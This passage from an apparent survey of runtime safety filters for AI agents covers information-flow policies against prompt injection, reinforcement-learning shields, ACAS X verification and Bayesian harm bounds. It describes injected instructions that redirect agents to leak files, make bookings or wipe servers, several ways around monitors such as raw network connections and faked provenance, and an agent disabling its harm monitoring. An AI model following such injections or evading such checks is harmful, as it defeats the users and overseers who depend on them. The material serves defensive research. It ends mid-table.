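FORGE works out the last two columns from facts and rules. The facts are that $v_3$ is untrusted input, that $v_5$ is sensitive input, that $v_6$ is an external send, and which events depend on which. Palumbo and colleagues write the rules in Datalog, a logical language that originated in database research. The statement to the left of each arrow holds if everything to the right of it holds:

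$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Tainted}(e)&\leftarrow\text{UntrustedInput}(e)\\
\text{Tainted}(e)&\leftarrow\text{DependsOn}(e,e'),\ \text{Tainted}(e')\\
\text{HasSecret}(e)&\leftarrow\text{SensitiveInput}(e)\\
\text{HasSecret}(e)&\leftarrow\text{DependsOn}(e,e'),\ \text{HasSecret}(e')\\
\text{Deny}(a)&\leftarrow\text{ExternalSend}(a),\ \text{Tainted}(a),\ \text{HasSecret}(a)
\end{aligned}$$

The second and fourth rules are recursive, which is how a label spreads along a chain of any length. To run the rules by hand, apply all of them to everything known so far, add the conclusions, and repeat:

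1. The facts about inputs make $v_3$ tainted and $v_5$ secret.
2. FORGE assumes that whatever a language model produces depends on every message it was shown. So $v_4$ and $v_6$ become tainted through $v_3$, and $v_6$ becomes secret through $v_5$.
3. The result $v_5$ depends on the call $v_4$, so it becomes tainted too. The email $v_6$ is now an external send with both labels, and the last rule denies it.
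4. Another pass adds nothing, so the evaluation stops.

FORGE then blocks the email. The agent can still send the user the summary they wanted, because that isn't an external send. If the agent had written to the outside address before opening the internal file, the email would have been tainted but not secret, and the rule would have allowed it. The rule therefore prevents data theft but not, say, spam sent at the vendor's request.

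### Why there is always one verdict

The evaluation must end because the rules never create new events. With seven events and three possible conclusions about each, there are at most 21 conclusions, and every pass except the last adds at least one. The order in which the engine applies the rules does not affect the result.

Rules containing "not" must be applied in the right order. If a rule denies a protected call when the agent does *not* have approval, the engine must work out who has approval before applying it. Datalog with "stratified" negation guarantees that such an order exists by excluding circular rules that involve "not". Without this restriction, somebody could write that A is allowed if B isn't and that B is allowed if A isn't, which has two consistent answers.

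FORGE blocks an action if the rules yield a denial, even if they also yield a permission. It allows the action if they yield only a permission, and applies a preset default if they yield neither. Rules can also call outside functions, including a language model that evaluates text. FORGE still acts on a single decision in that case, but the model may evaluate the same text differently next time.

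### What the guarantee assumes

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies never runs, as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the facts are true. As with LeanGuard, the policy also has to be correct, and any of these three conditions can fail.

FORGE intercepts calls where an agent framework passes them to tools, and in common libraries for web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses both interception points.

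If an operation starts several tasks at once, FORGE may check an action before it has recorded everything that influenced the action. The missing dependencies hide influences from the check, whereas surplus ones would only cause extra blocking. Other systems collect provenance in ways that seem easier to corrupt. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instructs the model, in the agent's prompt, to report the source of each argument, so an injection that misleads the model might also falsify the record unless something else checks it.

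In one of FORGE's tests, an attack succeeded a few times because the policy had no rule comparing prices. The user wanted the highest-rated hotel in Paris below a certain price from 1 to 5 May. The hidden instruction was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates. That hotel was in a trusted catalogue and the dates matched the request, so the policy allowed the booking.

### When the recommendation is the leak

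In the same tests, FORGE checked tool calls but not the agent's final answer. One hidden instruction was to recommend the attacker's hotel, and in some runs the agent did so without making a tool call that FORGE could block. This gap is serious for a decision support agent because its purpose is to make recommendations.

A recommendation can also reveal private information. Palumbo and colleagues describe a personal assistant whose memory contains everything its owner, Alex, has told it. Alex's manager asks whether Alex is free for a meeting. The first draft of the answer mentions medical appointments, dinner with parents and stress over a failed pitch. A language model checks the draft against a rule that forbids giving reasons, and rejects it. The second draft gives only times. Even so, the manager learns that Alex is unavailable for two whole days and may draw conclusions from that.

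*SPA* (2026) treats the user's screen as another destination for information. It checks every item before display, replaces forbidden ones with a redaction marker and shows the rest. This works when the secret appears in the text, but a recommendation can also reveal a secret it doesn't state. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls a flow explicit if pieces of the data appear in the output, possibly transformed, and implicit if the data only determines what the agent decides to do. For example, if the hospital's agent advises an outside contractor to disconnect a server at two in the morning, the contractor can guess that there has been a break-in, even though the advice doesn't mention one.

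Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers only explicit flows, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may still infer something about secret data. To prevent this, the filter would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

Refusals can also leak information. If a filter blocks an email because the attachment contains patient records, the agent learns what is in the attachment and can pass that on in its next message. *Causality Laundering* (2026) therefore records denied actions as possible influences on the agent's later actions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) limits the leak with a checker that receives the protected records and the proposed output and returns only "safe" or "blocked". An agent that can submit many variants could still learn a good deal from these answers.

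### When everything is tainted

The sensitive file in the vendor example was tainted, although nobody had tampered with it, because the agent opened it after reading the vendor's document. Everything the agent does from then on is tainted too. Suppose the user next asks it to tell the vendor "we will reply on Monday". The message contains nothing from either file, but it gets both labels and FORGE denies it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

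In an ordinary program, one can trace which variables went into a result, but a language model mixes its whole context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts affected its output. A cautious monitor therefore has to treat the output as depending on all of them.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, illustrates a drawback of this approach and partly fixes it. In the basic design, the whole conversation has one label. As soon as a tool returns an untrusted email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the agent may not take any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. If the user wants their latest emails forwarded to a colleague, the model can put the variable in the call's message field without seeing what the emails say.

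Some tasks depend on what the emails say, such as adding a calendar entry only if one of them contains a meeting request. FIDES can pass the emails to a second model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also marks it as a yes-or-no value, and a policy may accept it because an attacker who controls the email controls only one bit. Whether that bit is harmless depends on the question. If the question is whether the logs show that the server needs wiping, an intruder who can alter the logs could use that bit to get the server wiped.

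Palumbo and colleagues compared FIDES's policy with their own on the same office, travel and banking tasks. Attacks rarely succeeded under either policy, but the agent completed 62.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks under theirs and 33.2 per cent under FIDES's. They tested both policies with the benchmark's standard agent, which doesn't hide data in variables, so the result is evidence against labelling the whole context but provides little evidence about FIDES as a complete system.

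Deliberate exceptions to the rules also let an agent get work done. Declassification releases a particular secret, and endorsement accepts particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Microsoft describes such a policy for posting in a group chat. The agent may post if nothing untrusted has influenced the call, on the assumption that the user then meant to share the information. Otherwise, it must ask a person before posting unless every member of the chat is allowed to read the message.

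### Rules on single arguments

The policy that did better in that comparison checks where individual arguments came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to determine the body of the email, but it must not determine the recipient.

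A filter could make one decision about the whole call, based on its least trusted argument. In the proper email, the body is untrusted. In an attack where the page has also supplied the recipient, the least trusted argument is again untrusted. Both calls get the same decision, so the filter either blocks the proper email or allows the attack. Fan and colleagues prove that every filter of this type must make one of these errors in some settings.

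Their own monitor, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and each role a minimum level of trust. With $\tau(v_i)$ for the trust in the value of argument $i$, and $\tau_i^{\min}$ for the minimum its role requires, PACT allows a call only if

$$\tau(v_i)\ge\tau_i^{\min}\quad\text{for every argument } i$$

A value made from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one and keeps a list of all its sources. The trust level and list must stay with the value across steps, because otherwise an attacker could have the agent save an address in a calendar note and read it back later, when it would look like the user's own data.

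PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios when it had the correct roles and sources. Assigning these automatically is harder, partly because an argument called "query" may be a harmless search phrase in one tool and a database command in another. On 20 real tools, Fan and colleagues' software assigned the right role 87.1 per cent of the time and the right source 77.4 per cent.

PACT is also not meant to stop an injection that persuades the agent to use a dangerous tool with fully trusted values. If the technician asks for a report on a server, hidden text in the logs might get the agent to wipe that server, and the server's name would be trusted because it came from the technician. Palumbo and colleagues' policy covers this case by requiring the user to have asked for the kind of effect in question, such as a deletion. Nothing the agent reads later can supply that consent.

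Their rule for destinations is close to PACT's. A call that sends something out under untrusted influence fails if any destination is not "anchored":

$$\text{Deny}(a)\leftarrow\text{IsSink}(a),\ \text{Tainted}(a),\ \text{DestValue}(a,v),\ \neg\text{Anchored}(v)$$

An address is anchored if it appears in the user's request or in a record the operator maintains. The message to the vendor about Monday would pass if the operator had the vendor's address on file. A separate rule rejects a blank destination, which would otherwise pass because there is nothing to check. But if the test just searches the request for the address, "don't copy this to eve@example.com" would make Eve an authorised recipient.

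Users often describe a target without naming it. When a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, all the file names come from a listing, so provenance can't identify the right one. The policy instead works out the largest file from the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. Palumbo and colleagues found two ways to bypass this check. After deleting the largest file, the agent could read the listing again and be allowed to delete the next largest. Or a search could return only a record the attacker chose, which would then count as the largest. They prevented both by denying the deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows that a different file is the largest.

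For the hospital, rules on arguments can ensure that the agent recommends action on the server the technician asked about. But the logs are the evidence for choosing between isolating the server and resetting the credentials, so the rules can't make that choice independent of the logs. An intruder who can write to the logs can still influence which response looks best.

### Constraints while the model is writing

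FORGE, FIDES and PACT all check an action after the model has proposed it. CoDA, the system presented in *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), applies constraints earlier, while the model is still composing the call. It works with diffusion language models, which start with a sequence of blanks or random words and revise the whole sequence over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

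At each step, the model predicts what the finished text will be. CoDA finds tool names and sensitive arguments, such as recipients or web addresses, in the prediction and suppresses any values that the policy for the task doesn't authorise. The model then continues from the corrected prediction. Suppose the user wants to share a report with Alice, but there is a hidden instruction to send it to Eve. When "Eve" appears in the recipient field, CoDA suppresses it and the model fills in "Alice" instead. CoDA applies the constraint to complete values because models build words from fragments. If Alice and Bob were both authorised and CoDA checked each fragment separately, it could accept "Al" followed by "ob".

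The agent therefore makes a call that is permitted, at least in these fields, instead of refusing. The rest of the message may still reflect the injection, so a message that the attacker wrote for Eve might now go to Alice. CoDA has further constraints for links and protected content, but it doesn't check the meaning of free text. It also needs access to the model's word probabilities at every step, whereas FORGE needs no information about the model it monitors.

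CoDA fixes its policy before the agent reads anything untrusted, so rewording an injection can't change the policy. In tests, no attack succeeded against policies that people had revised over several rounds, even when the attacker could refine the injection up to 100 times. When a language model wrote the policies from the user's request alone, attacks succeeded in about a tenth of the banking scenarios.

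Like Conseca's policies, CoDA's policies can't include information the agent hasn't found yet, such as the account number on a bill the user wants paid. In the banking tests, CoDA's constraint on arguments covered only values from the user's request or existing account records, and it didn't apply when there were no such values. The policy could still limit the agent to the payment tool, but it couldn't restrict whom the agent paid.

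## Excluding actions that lead to unavoidable harm later

Some actions do no immediate harm and break no rule, but leave the decision maker with no safe action afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

A shield is a filter, computed in advance from a model of the environment, that permits an action only if the decision maker can still avoid harm afterwards, whatever the environment does. Agent-C's check is weaker, because it allows a call if at least one continuation would satisfy the rules.

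Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, to limit wear, must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but if nobody draws water, 6 litres can arrive before the valve may close, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

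### Computing a shield by hand

In this version of the hospital example, the harm is the permanent loss of patient records. The server can be in five states, and the table lists the states that may follow each response.

| State | Keep watching | Reset credentials | Isolate | Wipe and restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No intruder, good backup | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Intruder on the server | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
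| 3. Intruder also has the password to the backups | 3 or 4 | 1 or 4 | 1 or 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 4. Intruder has deleted the backup | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 5 | 5 |
| 5. Records lost | | | | |

In state 3, the intruder may delete the backup before the technician's response takes effect. In state 4, the intruder's software may erase the records when it loses its connection, leaving nothing to restore.

Write $S$ for the set of all states, $H$ for the harmful ones and $\text{Post}(s,a)$ for the states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$. The computation starts with every state that is not harmful and repeatedly deletes those from which no action is sure to stay inside the remaining set:

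$$W_0=S\setminus H,\qquad W_{n+1}=\{s\in W_n:\ \text{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_n\ \text{for some action } a\}$$

It stops when a pass deletes nothing. With $W$ for the final set, the shield allows

$$\text{Allowed}(s)=\{a:\ \text{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W\}$$

For the hospital, the passes go as follows:

1. The starting set is {1, 2, 3, 4}.
2. Every response in state 4 may lead to state 5, so the first pass deletes state 4. State 3 survives for now, because a reset there leads to state 1 or 4 and both were in the set when the pass began.
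3. Every response in state 3 may lead to state 4 or 5, so the second pass deletes state 3.
4. Isolating the server in state 1 or 2 is sure to lead to state 1. The third pass deletes nothing, and the final set is {1, 2}.

In state 2, the shield allows the technician to reset the credentials, isolate the server or wipe it, but not to keep watching. Watching cannot lead to the loss of the hospital's records for at least three steps, but it may let the intruder get the password, and after that no response is certain to save the records.

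A filter that rejected only actions that could lose the records immediately would permit watching in states 2 and 3. If the server then reached state 4, that filter would reject every response. The shield never produces an empty list if the server starts in state 1 or 2, because each state in the final set has at least one allowed action and every allowed action keeps the server in the set. This shield does not protect clinical service, so the hospital would still need its separate limit of 0.10 on the probability of an outage.

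Preventing harm also does not guarantee that the problem gets solved. The shield would allow the technician to reset the credentials every hour indefinitely without removing the intruder. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, explains that requirements that something good eventually happens are harder to enforce. No finite history can prove that such a requirement has failed, so it is unclear when a shield should step in.

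### Lists, corrections and permissiveness

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the program has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Preemptive shielding resembles decision support because the technician receives three acceptable responses and can choose among them using knowledge that the model lacks, such as which wards are busy. A post-posed shield would take that decision away by isolating the server after the technician had decided to watch. Post-posed shields suit automatic controllers better, but *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield that steps in only at the last moment can make a system oscillate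 at the edge of the safe region.

The shield in the hospital example is "most permissive", meaning that it excludes no action that a guaranteed safe plan could use. A shield that allowed only isolation would be just as safe but would withhold two good options. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) describes the most permissive strategy as the list from which every safe strategy must take its actions. Any other action might lead to a deleted state, from which an unfavourable environment can force harm.

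How many actions a shield allows depends on its model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. In the real environment, that violation may be very unlikely or impossible. For example, the hospital's shield would forbid watching even if the intruder got the password only once in a million attempts.

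### Allowing a small probability of harm

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed shields for environments in which the probabilities matter. In the version that the overview describes, the shield looks $h$ steps ahead and calculates the lowest achievable probability of harm, $m_h(s)$, from each state:

$$m_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,m_{h-1}(s')$$

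Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. For harmful states $m_h$ is always 1, and for all others $m_0$ is 0. With $\epsilon$ for the limit, the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,m_{h-1}(s')\le\epsilon$$

Suppose that an hour of watching in state 2 gives the intruder the password with probability 0.05. The best response in state 3 then fails to save the backup with probability 0.20, and the best response in state 4 loses the records with probability 0.30. Looking three steps ahead, the risk from an hour of watching is

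$$0.05\times 0.20\times 0.30=0.003$$

and a limit of 0.01 permits it. Looking only two steps ahead, the calculated risk is zero, because the intruder cannot destroy the records that quickly. A very long horizon causes a different difficulty. If every step carries some small unavoidable risk, harm becomes practically certain in the end, and the shield would reject almost everything.

The calculation assumes that the technician will act as safely as possible after this hour, and the shield makes the same assumption again an hour later. A technician who plans to watch for four hours, and to respond properly if the intruder gets the password, has a total risk of

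$$0.06\,(1-0.95^4)\approx 0.011$$

which is over the limit, although the shield approved each hour. The overview accepts this weakness. The alternative is a risk budget, which is harder to compute.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can, in general, both enforce the limit and allow every safe plan. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) Their proof uses an example that amounts to a coin toss. After either result, the agent can choose a safe action or one that is certain to cause harm, and the total probability of harm must be at most 0.5.

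An agent that would choose the harmful action after only one result of the coin toss, whether heads or tails, meets this limit. An agent that would choose it after both causes harm with probability 1. When the coin lands heads, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done after tails. If the shield allows the harmful action after both results, the agent that would choose it after both breaks the limit. If it forbids the action after either result, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. A filter faces the same obstacle when it has to apply a limit to a whole plan but can observe only one action at a time.

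Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path that did not occur. It tracks the risk taken on the actual path and allows only the safest actions once that risk passes the limit. In experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weak. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a shield that tolerates no risk.

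A saturated shield, as Heck and colleagues call it, falls between the two and sets in advance where the risk is permitted. In the coin example, it could allow the harmful action after heads and forbid it after tails. Adding another permission would then break the limit. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from logs of past behaviour. The shields stay safe throughout, but a permissive one can require a very large log.

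Allowing a small risk can make a large difference to the result. In a demonstration in the overview, a simulated drone had to deliver a package in wind that could blow it off course. It flew all the way round a building when the risk limit was zero, but took a shorter route between buildings when the limit was 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps. With these two higher limits, it also learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero limit or no shield.

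### Large and partly unknown environments

The time to compute a basic shield grows in proportion to the size of the model, but that size grows exponentially with the number of components. A hospital with 40 servers, each in one of five states, has about $9\times10^{27}$ combinations. The overview reports that current methods can handle billions of states, partly by leaving out everything that does not affect safety. If the servers cannot affect one another, for example, the hospital can compute a small shield for each server, but this does not work if an intruder can move between them.

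Speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so they have infinitely many possible values. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides these values into a grid and computes a shield for its cells. A finer grid gives a more precise shield but takes more memory, so the tool compresses the shield into a decision tree. It also uses simulations to approximate which cells each action can lead to. If the simulations miss a rare transition, the shield could allow an action it should block.

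Limits on how fast something changes make the model larger again, because the shield has to check several recent states together. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) extends the deletion algorithm to these short histories. With 1,000 states, there are a million possible pairs, but a speed limit allows only a few states to follow any given one, so the software can skip most pairs.

Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee covers only environments that behave as the model permits, so a shield built from the wrong model can allow actions that lead to harm. For example, the technician's reset might sometimes alert the intruder, who then steals the password before losing access. The table should then list state 3 as a possible result of a reset in state 2, and the shield should forbid the reset. If that entry is missing, the shield allows the reset.

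When the transition probabilities are unknown, software can estimate them from experience. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a set of possible models that contains the true one with high confidence, and computes a shield that is safe for the whole set. In its experiments, shields based on single best estimates sometimes violated their safety limits. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent gathers data. Another approach uses a backup controller simple enough to verify. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), this controller takes over only when necessary, so nobody has to verify the agent's more complicated learned behaviour.

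The technician may also not know which state the server is in. If the logs look the same in states 2 and 3, a safe response has to work in both, but no response is sure to work in state 3. The shield then cannot offer any response, even if the server is in state 2. According to the overview, exact planning with partial observation is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm, although researchers have built cautious shields for some of these problems.

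### Verified advice to pilots

ACAS X advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. In 2026 the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, recommended that the FAA require a version for helicopters in the country's busiest airspace once the technical standard is ready.

ACAS X is a decision support agent that scores each possible advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and gives the pilot the one with the highest expected value. The scores come from a large table that its designers computed in advance. A near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a large negative value. Every advisory also has a small negative value, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them constantly. The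 scores therefore balance safety against convenience without guaranteeing either.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out separately when each advisory is safe. Take an instruction to climb. They assume that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the required rate, and then climbs at least that fast. The gentlest response that complies gives the lowest possible path, and every other permitted path lies above it. An intruder (their word for the other aircraft) is safe if it always stays far enough below this lowest path or far enough to the side. With $r$ for the initial horizontal distance, $h$ for the intruder's height relative to the pilot's aircraft, and $(r_n,h_n)$ for the points on the lowest path, all drawn relative to the intruder's motion, the condition in feet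 is

$$\text{at every moment:}\quad |r-r_n|>500\quad\text{or}\quad h-h_n<-100$$

Suppose two aircraft at the same height approach each other at 500 feet per second from 3,500 feet away, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after 6 seconds. By then, a pilot who reacts immediately has climbed about 111 feet, just enough to satisfy the condition, but one who flies level for 5 seconds before reacting has climbed only 4 feet. Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a reaction time to the model. Using a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, they proved that no near collision can occur if every advisory passes the corresponding test and the pilot responds as assumed.

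This condition rules out some useful advisories because it requires that the pilot stay safe while following the same advisory forever. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. For these cases, Jeannin and colleagues defined a "safeable" region, in which a later advisory can still prevent a near collision. This is similar to a shield, since an advisory is acceptable if it leaves a safe way to continue.

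They then compared both conditions with the scores in version 13 of the ACAS X table, at 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. Each comparison took about eight days on ten computers. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the system's advisory failed the test and another available advisory would have passed it.

The stricter test covered 196 billion combinations in which no advisory was in force and found about 15 billion counterexamples. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X would have corrected its advice in time. The safeable test found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, or at most about 0.14 per cent of the combinations. These figures do not measure how often ACAS X gives bad advice in flight, since the table includes many situations that aircraft seldom encounter. The conditions are also cautious,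 so an advisory can fail the test and still be safe.

In some of the counterexamples, ACAS X gave clearly bad advice. In one, a pilot was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that was 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending. Without any advice, the pilot would have passed about 560 feet above it. ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb. If the pilot had levelled off immediately and received no further advice, the two aircraft would have passed within about 30 feet of each other vertically. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

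In another case, ACAS X gave advice that no later advice could correct. The pilot was descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above was descending at 3,000. ACAS X advised the pilot to maintain the descent. Later, it could order a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, still slower than the intruder's, and the pilot could not have responded to an order to climb in time. An instruction to climb at the start would have avoided the near collision.

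Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of ACAS X, not a verification. They checked only the points stored in the table, while the real system also calculates scores between those points. They also assumed that both aircraft's positions are known exactly and that the intruder never changes its vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lets the intruder make its own decisions, including ones that interfere with the pilot's escape. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method for deriving such safe regions automatically.

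### When people do not follow the advice

The proofs about ACAS X assume that the pilot complies, but the TCAS record suggests that pilots often do not. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports on radar data covering nine million flight hours in Europe. Pilots followed 38 per cent of the advisories correctly, and in 58 per cent of cases they did not follow the advice or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, puts the opposite responses alone at 34 per cent.

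Compliance improved for some types of advisory that lasted at least 12 seconds. But compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent, FlightGlobal reports, and about half of the pilots did not reach the required rate. Eurocontrol, which carried out the study, said it could not directly determine whether these responses had made flying less safe.

Pilots report much better compliance than the radar analysis shows. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15 per cent of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Some of the gap may come from pilots who believed they had complied but responded too slowly or too gently for the radar analysis to count it. A weak response also counts as non-compliance in a proof that assumes a minimum acceleration within a few seconds.

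Including disobedience in the model is the obvious remedy, but it quickly leaves too few safe options. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed their simulated pilot a longer delay and more freedom to accelerate during it, the number of combinations with no safeable advisory rose from 11.0 billion to 14.2 billion.

If the technician in the hospital example may ignore any recommendation and keep watching, every recommendation in state 2 may lead to state 3, so the algorithm deletes state 2. Every recommendation in state 1 may lead to state 2, so the algorithm deletes state 1 as well. No state is left, and the shield cannot approve any advice. The hospital could instead estimate how often the technician complies and use a probabilistic shield, but the limit on harm would then be only as reliable as that estimate.

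## Estimating the probability of harm under uncertainty

To apply the hospital's limit of 0.10, the filter has to estimate the probability of an outage from little evidence, because few of this intruder's attacks have been observed. An interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, but not why. Another approach is to list possible models of how the world works, calculate the probability of harm under each, and decide how much weight to give the pessimistic ones.

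*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares estimating the probability of harm under uncertainty to consulting a committee. Each member has a theory about the world, and one unknown member is right. A majority vote may overrule that member. Following the member who predicts the most harm is always cautious enough, but that member's theory may hardly fit the evidence. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both pessimistic and plausible.

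### Averaging the theories or trusting a pessimistic one

The filter gives each theory $\tau$ a prior weight $P(\tau)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule when observations $D$ arrive:

$$P(\tau\mid D)=\frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}$$

Here $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability of the observations if $\tau$ is true. Suppose the hospital's filter has three theories about what the wards will do if the technician isolates the server.

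| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of an outage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wards have a full local copy of the records | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| They have a partial copy | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| They have no working copy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |

The products add up to 0.090, the average probability of an outage, so a filter that uses the average approves isolation. A cautious filter uses the probability of an outage under the theory with the largest product. Here that is the "no copy" theory, which gives 0.60, far over the limit, so the cautious filter does not approve isolation.

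If the weights are right, the probability is 0.090 and the cautious filter has raised a false alarm. But the weights depend on a chosen prior. Moving 0.02 of weight from "full copy" to "no copy" raises the average to about 0.102, and isolation no longer passes. The cautious decision is more stable because it changes only if the weight of "no copy" drops below about 0.027.

### The bounds and what they assume

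The rule of the largest product has a guarantee when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The filter's theories must all be different, it must be possible to number them, and the true theory $\tau^*$ must be among them with a prior weight above zero. With enough data, the true theory then almost surely ends up with more weight than any other. Write $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm under $\tau$, and $\tilde\tau$ for the theory with the largest product. From that point on,

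$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The first inequality holds because the true theory has the most weight, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^*\mid D)$ gives $h(\tau^*)\le h(\tilde\tau)$, so the true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious estimate. But nobody knows how much data is enough. With too little data, the true theory could have a weight of 0.01 and predict an outage with certainty. Its product would be only 0.01, and the filter would still use 0.60.

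An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it did earlier. Without independence, the true theory may never get the most weight, but its weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior value. Bengio and colleagues show that the reciprocal of this weight does not rise on average, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior value.

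The filter can therefore ignore theories with very little weight. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. Call the theories it keeps at time $t$ the set $I_t^\alpha$. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h_t(\tau^*,x)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in I_t^\alpha}h_t(\tau,x)\quad\text{for every time } t \text{ and every action } x$$

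In the example, the ratio is 0.20/0.90, or 22 per cent, for "partial copy" and 0.10/1.00, or 10 per cent, for "no copy". With $\alpha=0.15$, the filter drops "no copy", gets a maximum of 0.08 and approves isolation. With $\alpha=0.05$, it keeps all three theories and rejects isolation. If the theories began with equal weights and the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below $0.05/3\approx 0.017$, so the filter must reject isolation for the guarantee to hold. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for dependent data, the largest product divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. Here that is $0.060/0.017\approx 3.6$, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

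Both guarantees depend chiefly on the true theory having some prior weight, and nobody can check this for a real hospital. Suppose a coin is fair, but the filter considers only two theories, one that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and one that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time. The weight then swings between them forever, at times almost all on one theory and at times almost all on the other. In other cases the weight settles on whichever theories best predict the observations, and those may be badly wrong about harm.

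A related difficulty is that the filter learns about harm from records. While the monitoring works, the theory "this causes an outage" and the theory "this causes the monitoring system to record an outage" make the same predictions, so no data collected during that time can distinguish them. Their predictions differ for an action that switches the monitoring off. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the set, and the filter can then reject the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

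### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filters in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times per episode. Each action has some of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features add to its average reward. If the reward at any step exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about equal to the best action's expected average reward, so the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

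Each filter blocked actions whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. The researchers repeated the test with different limits, running up to 10,000 episodes each time. An episode also ended if the filter rejected all ten actions.

| Estimate that the filter used | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true list, which a real filter could not know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
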